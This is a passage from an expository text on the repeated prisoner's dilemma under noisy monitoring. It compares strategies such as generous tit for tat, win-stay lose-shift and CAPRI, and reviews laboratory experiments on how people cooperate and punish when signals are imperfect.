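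Setting *q* too low does much less harm than setting it too high. If both players use *q* = 0.6 at η = 0.05, each averages 0.969. Either could raise their own average only to 0.970 by always cooperating, and would get 0.93 by always defecting. If both use *q* = 0.8, each averages 0.988, but either could get 1.215 by always defecting.

Molander's claim that players can be generous without the risk of exploitation is true in the example only in the sense that a defector can't gain by exploiting them. A permanent defector gets 0.972 against a generous player with *q* = 0.63, the same as a cooperator would, but the generous player averages −0.32.

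The largest safe *q* is the same with execution errors. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) gives it as 1 − *c*/[(1 − 2*e*)*b*], where *c* is the cost of cooperating and *b* the benefit to the other player. The payoff is lower, at 1 − 1.5*e*, because an accidental defection reduces the players' total payoff even before anyone responds to it.

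For games that don't reduce to a fixed cost and benefit, two kinds of defection have to be checked, even without errors. A player who defects once and then cooperates gains T − R and afterwards loses R − S with probability 1 − *q*. A player who always defects averages *q*T + (1 − *q*)P. Neither does better than steady cooperation if *q* is at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and at most (R − P)/(T − P). The preprint of *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* combines these two limits. Both equal 2/3 in the running example. With Axelrod's payoffs they are 1/3 and 1/2, so a player should forgive at most one defection in three.

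### Win-stay, lose-shift

A player who uses win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move that brought T or R and changes one that brought P or S. The player therefore cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round.

Suppose both players use win-stay, lose-shift and X defects by mistake. X gets 1.5 and defects again, while Y gets −0.5 and switches to defection. Both then get 0, so both switch back to cooperation. The same sequence follows if X defects because it misread Y's previous move. The two players return to cooperation without a second error, which two tit-for-tat players would need.

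Players pay for this reliability, since every misreading sets off the whole sequence. After a round in which their moves matched, each player cooperates with probability 1 − η, and after any other round with probability η. Their moves match with probability (1 − η)² + η², so they cooperate in a share

[(1 − η)² + η²](1 − η) + 2η²(1 − η)

of rounds, or 86% at η = 0.05. In generous tit for tat, a player ignores nearly two thirds of bad signals, which at low error rates makes the loss about one sixth as large.

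A permanent defector gets T and P in alternate rounds against win-stay, lose-shift, because the other player keeps switching back to cooperation. Defecting therefore does at least as well as cooperating unless 2R is greater than T + P. In the example, the defector averages 0.75, less than the 1 from cooperating, but the win-stay, lose-shift player averages −0.25. A tit-for-tat player would have lost only the first round. With Axelrod's payoffs, 2R and T + P are both 6, so a defector does as well as a cooperator.

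The rule also requires more patient players than grim trigger does. Someone who defects once gains 0.5 now and loses 1 in the next round, so δ must be at least 1/2, compared with 1/3 for grim trigger. Execution errors tighten this condition because they multiply by 1 − 2*e* both a player's influence on whether the moves match and the value of a match. Even players who don't discount then need (1 − 2*e*)² to be at least 1/2, which fails when *e* exceeds about 0.146, whereas generous tit for tat remains an equilibrium up to *e* = 1/3.

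Like grim trigger, win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium when misreadings are private and independent, because a player who sees a bad signal after mutual cooperation does better to ignore it. Over the next two rounds, the player earns 1.5 and then 0 by following the rule, but 1 in each round by ignoring the signal. Generous tit for tat with the largest safe *q* avoids this problem because it is an equalizer.

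In evolving populations with execution errors, win-stay, lose-shift often does best. Imhof and colleagues calculated how a large population divides its time among four strategies when errors and mutations are rare and players with higher payoffs reproduce more. The strategies were always cooperating, always defecting, tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift. With 10,000 players, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the population spent practically all its time at win-stay, lose-shift, even after they added generous tit for tat. At a benefit of 2, it spent 92% of its time at always defecting. Adding generous tit for tat with *q* = 0.1 reduced that share to 30%, with 67% spent at generous tit for tat.

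Win-stay, lose-shift players prosper because they exploit unconditional cooperators. After a mistake, a win-stay, lose-shift player keeps defecting against an unconditional cooperator until the next mistake. In the example, the first player averages 1.25 and the second 0.25. This keeps unconditional cooperators from spreading and opening the way to defectors, as they can in a population of tit-for-tat players. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, identified the same advantage in simulations of probabilistic strategies.

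Tit for tat can help win-stay, lose-shift prevail. When constant defection is its only rival, win-stay, lose-shift needs a benefit of more than three times the cost to prevail, and in the running example the benefit is exactly three times the cost. When tit for tat is also present, twice the cost is enough, because tit-for-tat players can invade a population of defectors and then give way to win-stay, lose-shift. Tit for tat itself took up less than 2% of the time at every benefit that Imhof and colleagues list for the four strategies.

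The repair depends on simultaneous moves. If players move in turn and X defects by mistake, they do not return to steady cooperation, and each cooperates in only one move out of three until another error occurs. Park and colleagues prove that when moves alternate and execution errors occur, no deterministic strategy that depends only on each player's last move can sustain cooperation. One randomised strategy that works is to cooperate whenever the other player did, defect after being exploited, and cooperate with a set probability after mutual defection, about 0.65 for the example's payoffs and an error rate of 2%. Generous tit for tat also works.

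Both players must also use the same rule. Win-stay, lose-shift is one of the "all-or-none" strategies, in which players cooperate if their moves matched in each of the last *k* rounds. If player X uses *k* = 1 and player Y uses *k* = 2, then after one mistake X keeps trying to restart cooperation a round too early. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) studies players who instead keep a running score of how consistent both players' actions have been and cooperate when it passes a threshold. Two such players can correct errors even if their thresholds differ.

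### Remembering more than the last round

Tit for tat protects its user from exploitation but turns one mistake into a long run of retaliation. Players who use generous tit for tat or win-stay, lose-shift end the retaliation but do badly against a permanent defector. Players who remember two rounds can both resist exploitation and restore cooperation after a mistake, at least when both see what each of them did.

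Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, set three requirements for a strategy. Two players who use it must cooperate almost always when execution errors are rare. No opponent may earn more than the user in the long run. The user must also earn more than an unconditional cooperator, which prevents such cooperators from spreading. No strategy with one round of memory meets all three requirements, and only four of the 65,536 deterministic strategies with two rounds of memory do.

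Yi and colleagues chose TFT-ATFT from the four strategies. A player using it normally plays tit for tat, but after making a mistake does the opposite of the other player's last move until cooperation returns or the other player defects twice in a row. The strategy needs two rounds of memory because the player has to compare their own last move with the one tit for tat required. In simulations against all 16 deterministic strategies that remember one round, with an error rate of 1%, TFT-ATFT took over almost the whole population from 99.3% of the starting mixtures.

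If two users of a strategy cooperate almost fully, and no opponent can outscore a user, then the strategy is in equilibrium with itself. Suppose X and Y both use the strategy, and Y switches to another and averages *y*. X then gets at least *y*, and their average payoffs can't sum to more than 2R, so *y* is at most R, which is about what Y was getting before.

Murase and Baek (2020) call strategies with both properties "friendly rivals". In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, they searched all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ deterministic strategies with three rounds of memory and found about seven trillion friendly rivals, or one in 2.6 million. They singled out CAPRI, named for the initials of its five rules: cooperate after mutual cooperation, accept punishment for your own mistake, punish a defection once, recover cooperation if either player cooperates after a run of mutual defection,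 and in all other cases defect.

The following table shows what happens if X defects by mistake and both players use the same strategy. The loss is each player's average shortfall from full cooperation, including the round of the mistake.

| Strategy | X's moves from the mistake on | Y's moves | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | D C D C … | C D C D … | 0.5 per round until the next error |
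| Generous tit for tat, *q* = 2/3 | varies | varies | 0.75 |
| CAPRI | D C C | C D C | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D D C | C D C | 1.5 |
| TFT-ATFT | D D C C | C D D C | 2 |

No friendly rival can restore cooperation faster than CAPRI after X defects by mistake, because Y has to defect once to equalize their payoffs. Under CAPRI and TFT-ATFT, X and Y finish with equal payoffs. Under win-stay, lose-shift, X's payoff is 2 higher than Y's but 0.5 lower than it would have been without the mistake.

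Contrite tit for tat restores cooperation as quickly as CAPRI by tracking each player's "standing". A player who defects without justification loses good standing and regains it by cooperating while the other player retaliates. Murase and Baek represent this strategy with four internal states, but a player who relied only on past moves would need an infinitely long record of them.

All these repairs require X to know who made the mistake, which a misreading prevents. Suppose X misreads Y's cooperation as defection under TFT-ATFT. X defects, thinking that Y strayed first, and Y retaliates, thinking that X did. Neither sees a mistake of their own to make up for, so they take turns defecting, like tit-for-tat players. Tracing the same misreading through CAPRI's published table of moves leads to mutual defection within four rounds. One more misreading doesn't end the mutual defection, but one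 accidental act of cooperation does.

Yi and colleagues therefore claim resilience to misreading only if it is much rarer than execution errors. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020), which adapts the five rules to larger groups, also claims that players can correct sufficiently rare misreadings. In the observation-error model, which has no execution errors, the longer memory of TFT-ATFT or CAPRI doesn't repair a single misreading.

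Even for execution errors, the guarantees hold in the limit of rare errors and for players who don't discount future payoffs. They also require many more rounds than it takes for an error to occur, which means many hundreds of rounds at a mistake rate of 1%.

### Partner strategies with longer memory

The published version of *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, by Glynatsi, Akin, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), covers players who respond to the other's last *n* moves. A partner strategy never defects first and is in equilibrium with itself. For a strategy that only counts defections to be a partner, each defection among the other player's last *n* moves must lower the chance of cooperating by at least *c*/(*nb*). With *n* = 2 in the running example, a player may cooperate with probability at most 5/6 after one defection and 2/3 after two.

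Almost all partner strategies remain approximate equilibria when execution errors are vanishingly rare, but tit for tat must be an exception. When both players use tit for tat, a player who stops retaliating raises their average payoff from 0.5 to nearly 1.

Much less is known at a fixed positive error rate. Glynatsi and her co-authors prove that certain equalizers can sustain cooperation at such a rate. With one round of memory, generous tit for tat is the only one, and longer memory adds versions that punish with a delay. It is not known whether other partner strategies of this kind exist. Spreading the punishment over more rounds doesn't by itself raise payoffs. A player who gives half the usual response to each of the last two signals still averages 0.972 at η = 0.05, because each false signal lowers the average payoff by as much as before.

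Delaying punishment can also make a strategy less robust. In one set of simulations, players who remembered two rounds evolved to react more strongly to a defection in the last round than to one in the round before, although the two count equally in the equilibrium conditions. The evolving strategies almost always cooperated after full cooperation, and such strategies resist invaders better if they punish promptly.

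### How errors can stabilise cooperation

Without errors, nobody defects in a population where everyone plays tit for tat, so a player who would forgive any defection does exactly as well as the rest. Such players can multiply by chance until defectors can exploit them. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that every deterministic strategy is vulnerable when there are no errors.

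In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), Robert Boyd showed how errors remove the vulnerability. If players always have some chance of making a mistake, every sequence of moves occurs sooner or later, and strategies that differ only in their response to a defection no longer earn the same. A deterministic strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence. In the running example, an unconditional cooperator in a population of win-stay, lose-shift players averages 1 without errors, the same as the others. With rare execution errors, the cooperator averages about 0.25 and the win-stay, lose-shift players almost 1.

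A modified version of tit for tat meets Boyd's condition, but so does unconditional defection. Errors can therefore protect a cooperative population without helping cooperation get started in a population of defectors.

Later work suggests that errors favour some strategies over others. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Pujals, 2012) finds that unforgiving strategies lose ground to forgiving ones in populations of patient players who rarely make mistakes. Two grim-trigger players defect for ever after the first mistake, so their average payoff falls towards that of mutual defection as they become more patient. *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* finds that mistakes can stabilise some forms of conditional cooperation, but only if the benefit of cooperating is neither too low nor too high relative to its cost.

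The advantage also depends on errors being rare. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* reports that, among deterministic strategies that respond to both players' last moves (including win-stay, lose-shift), repetition stops favouring cooperation once errors become frequent.

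## What people do when monitoring is noisy

Permanent defection is an equilibrium at every error rate, so we can use theory to work out how much cooperation players could sustain but not how much they will. Economists have studied how much people actually cooperate by having students play the repeated prisoner's dilemma on computers for small sums of money. After each round, a random draw decides whether the pair plays another, and the probability that they do serves as δ. When a game ends, the players start a new one with different partners, which gives them time to learn.

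Experiments record people's choices but not their strategies, so most researchers estimate the strategies with a method that Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette developed. Researchers list candidate strategies, assume that each person follows one of them with occasional slips, and calculate which mix of strategies makes the recorded choices most likely.

### Equal payoffs, different information

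Aoyagi and colleagues assigned 206 participants at New York University to perfect, public or private monitoring, with δ = 0.9. In the two noisy conditions, signals were correct 90% of the time and errors were independent. A cooperator received 46 points after a good signal and 8 after a bad one, while a defector received 54 and 16, respectively.

With these payoffs, two cooperators average 42.2 points and two defectors 19.8. Misreading shrinks the area of the feasible region by 38%, so players with perfect monitoring would have had a larger region if they had simply received 46 and 16. To avoid this, Aoyagi and colleagues added a lottery to the perfect-monitoring condition. Two cooperators saw each other's moves exactly, but each still had a one-in-ten chance of receiving 8 points instead of 46. The expected payoffs, and so the feasible region, were the same in all three conditions, and only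 the players' information differed.

On a scale where mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0, the gain from defecting was 0.36. The two-state strategy that works with private signals would give each player about 0.955, so noise need not lower patient players' payoffs by much. The cooperation rates in the table come from the last four games of each session. A lenient strategy does not always punish a single bad signal, and a forgiving one can return to cooperation after punishing.

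| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Share always defecting | 31% | 19% | 27% |
| Share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Share of forgiving strategies | 46% | 53% | 45% |

Noise did not reduce cooperation. Over all rounds, people cooperated significantly more with public signals than with perfect monitoring, and the rate with private signals did not differ significantly from either. With payoffs rescaled as in the running example, the average payoff equals the share of cooperative moves, so players with perfect monitoring earned 0.46 out of a possible 1. Their shortfall of 0.54 is about twelve times the 0.045 that the two-state strategy loses to errors, and much of it came from people who always defected.

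People adapted to the noise by punishing less readily. With perfect monitoring, the most common cooperative strategies were tit for tat (18%) and grim trigger (12%). With public signals, they were unconditional cooperation (20%) and defecting at least twice after two bad signals in a row (16%). With private signals, the most common one (20%) was to keep a running score that rises with each good signal and falls with each bad one, and to cooperate unless the score is negative. Leniency made sense because two grim-trigger players who reacted to every bad public signal would have averaged only 0.37.

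People's responses to signals fit the theory less well. If people used the two-state strategy, the gap between their cooperation rates after good and bad signals would have to be 0.29 with perfect monitoring and 0.37 with noisy signals, because players must respond more strongly to signals that are less reliable. The actual gaps were 0.35 with perfect monitoring, 0.25 with noisy public signals and 0.30 with noisy private ones.

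Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that noise reduced the cooperation rate from 68% to 40%. Their 80 participants at Purdue University played for 60, 48, 25 and 13 points, almost a rescaled version of the running example, again with δ = 0.9. In the noisy condition, the computer added a random amount between −24 and 24 to each payoff. This left the expected payoffs unchanged, but in about a quarter of rounds a player's payoff could have resulted from either move by the other player. With noise, always defecting became the most common strategy, and players misjudged the other player's move in about a third of the ambiguous rounds.

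The results may differ because Aoyagi and colleagues gave players a ready-made signal of known accuracy, while Evans and Sesmero left them to work out the other player's move from their own payoff and a rough hint about the other player's payoff. Evans and Sesmero also had no lottery in their noise-free condition, so some of the drop may be a reaction to random payoffs rather than to poor information. Only 36 people, in three sessions, played their noisy version.

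### Better signals, harsher punishment

In *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2016) had 108 participants at the University of Tokyo each play some games with private signals that were correct 90% of the time and others with signals that were correct 60% of the time. Cooperating cost 10 points and gave the other player 55, and the chance of another round was 29/30. Payoffs depended on the true actions, so the feasible payoffs were the same at both signal accuracies.

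People cooperated in 67% of moves with the accurate signals and 36% with the inaccurate ones. The highest payoff an equalizer can fix in this game, on the scale from 0 to 1, falls from 0.97 to 0.56. Cooperation fell, as the theory predicts, and in both cases the cooperation rate was about two thirds of that payoff.

People punished bad signals more when signals were accurate, but the theory requires them to punish more when signals are inaccurate. For cooperation to be worthwhile, a player's chance of cooperating must be 0.24 lower after a bad signal than after a good one when signals are accurate, and 0.94 lower when they are inaccurate. The observed gaps were 0.51 with accurate signals and 0.17 with inaccurate ones. A player who cooperated gave up 10 points. If people respond only to the last signal, the observed gaps imply that cooperating raised the player's payoff in the next round by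 about 22 points with accurate signals but only about 2 with inaccurate ones. With inaccurate signals, always defecting therefore earned the most, and the 36% who cooperated in a typical round lowered their own payoffs by doing so.

The same pattern appears when both players see one public signal. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, found that payoffs fall as noise increases. When noise is low, payoffs are below the theoretical maximum for players who always punish together, and when noise is high, they are above it. People don't make full use of accurate signals, but they keep cooperating when signals are too noisy to give them a selfish reason to.

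### Mistakes in carrying out a move

Fudenberg and colleagues ran their experiment with 384 participants at Harvard. A computer flipped one intended move in eight, and after each round there was a 7/8 chance of another. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. Two other treatments kept the benefit at 8, but one lowered the error rate to 1/16 and the other to zero. The table covers the last four games of each session.

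| Benefit divided by cost | Error rate | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, all rounds | Lenient | Forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 54% | 32% | 18% | 31% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 75% | 49% | 62% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 79% | 61% | 60% | 44% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 76% | 59% | 63% | 57% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 87% | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| 4 | 0 | 83% | 78% | 40% | 53% |

The last two columns include people who always cooperate, whom Aoyagi and colleagues leave out, so the shares in the two experiments are not directly comparable. In the error-free treatment, such people make up 24 of the 40 percentage points.

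When the benefit is 1.5 times the cost, permanent defection is the only equilibrium, and people cooperated much less than in the other treatments, as the theory predicts. Fudenberg and colleagues also conclude that people cooperate at ratios of 2 and 2.5 even though no strategy with one round of memory can sustain cooperation there. In fact, only deterministic strategies with one round of memory are ruled out. With these error and continuation rates, generous tit for tat is an equilibrium if the benefit is at least 1.52 times the cost, so it can sustain cooperation at 2 and 2.5, but 1.5 is just below the threshold.

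Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium when the benefit is four times the cost, and evolutionary models favour it, but its estimated share was never above 3% in this experiment or in that of Aoyagi and colleagues. It would also have earned less than most of the strategies people used. When the ratio of benefit to cost was 4, the most profitable of those was tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Always defecting earned 29% less, yet 23% of people did it. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that someone who almost never tries cooperating has little chance to learn that it is profitable. The population was not in equilibrium, since a player who defected once and then played tit for two tats would have earned slightly more than everyone else.

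Camerer and colleagues repeated the study in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016) and found a significant effect in the same direction as the original.

The last three rows of the table are a rare case in which the feasible region itself contracts, because the payoffs of executed moves stayed at 8, 6, 0 and −2 while the error rate changed. An error rate of 1/16 removes 23% of the region's area, and a rate of 1/8 removes 44%. Cooperation was about the same at error rates of zero and 1/16, and fell by about 20 percentage points at 1/8. Errors also hide intentions, and the treatments cannot separate this effect from the contraction. There is some reason to attribute the drop to hidden intentions, since execution errors leave the grim-trigger threshold unchanged when players know what was intended, and Rand and colleagues found that people who can see intentions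 mostly ignore accidental outcomes.

Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on observation errors, varying the error rate while holding fixed the payoff for each action and signal. In theory these errors do more harm than execution errors, but this also seems to be untested with human players.

### Signals that go wrong together

If two players' signals are always identical when their actions match, then whenever the signals differ, one player must have cooperated and the other defected. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, compared two treatments with public signals that were each wrong 20% of the time. In one treatment, the signals were identical whenever the players chose the same action and independent otherwise. In the other, they were always independent. Expected payoffs were the same in both treatments, the gain from defecting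 was 0.8 on the scale from 0 to 1, and δ was 0.8. Players could chat for two minutes before each game. The analysis covers 136 of the 144 participants, at the University of Konstanz.

With correlated signals, players can use a version of grim trigger that punishes only when the two signals differ. It never punishes two cooperators, and it catches a lone defector with probability 0.68 in each round. This strategy is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.54, whereas ordinary grim trigger with independent signals requires at least 0.81. The players' δ was slightly below 0.81, so Bao and colleagues predicted more cooperation with correlated signals.

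Cooperation was 78% with correlated signals and 79% with independent ones. People understood the correlation, and an estimated 56% of them used strategies that respond to mismatched signals, most of them choosing the new grim trigger. But some players defected, and those who detected a defection seldom forgave it. After cooperating and seeing a bad signal about the other player and a good one about themselves, people cooperated again 33% of the time if signals were correlated and 79% if they were independent. Over the first five rounds, cooperation fell by 19 percentage points with correlated signals and by 9 with independent ones. People with correlated signals were certain who had defected, so they didn't give the other player the benefit of the doubt that kept people with independent signals cooperating.

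Bao and colleagues predict no cooperative equilibrium with independent signals at δ = 0.8, but that follows only for grim trigger. Generous tit for tat needs a δ of just 0.74 in this game and could give each player an average payoff of 0.73. People didn't play generous tit for tat, though. The estimates classify 76% of them as unconditional cooperators, whom a permanent defector could have exploited without retaliation. The chat probably helped people cooperate, since nearly everyone used it to coordinate, but its effect is unknown because there was no treatment without chat.

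### How far choices reveal strategies

Someone who ignores a bad signal may be waiting for a second one, as in tit for two tats, or may forgive at random, as in generous tit for tat. The difference matters because generous tit for tat can be an equilibrium in these games, while a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating can exploit tit for two tats.

Kayaba and colleagues included many random strategies in their list of candidates and estimated that about 70% of people used some form of generous tit for tat. A signal from two rounds earlier changed the chance of cooperating by at most 13 percentage points. Fudenberg and colleagues instead attributed most of the leniency to longer memory. Their method mistook simulated generous players for people who wait for three defections before retaliating, but the result held when they added random strategies to their list. Both groups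 may be right, since Kayaba and colleagues used private signals and games expected to last 30 rounds, while Fudenberg and colleagues used public signals and games expected to last eight.

The estimates also depend on the list in other ways. When Bao and colleagues added 14 more strategies, the most common one with correlated signals changed from the new grim trigger to a lenient version of the ordinary one. Fudenberg and colleagues found with simulated data that the method can miss strategies that fewer than 5% of people use.

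Short games make it hard to study forgiveness. In an eight-round game with an error rate of 1/8, each player makes one mistake on average, and few rounds remain to see how long the punishment lasts. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore couldn't distinguish people who punish for three or more rounds from those who never forgive. Review strategies need hundreds of rounds of evidence, so they couldn't be used even in Tokyo, where the longest possible game was 98 rounds.
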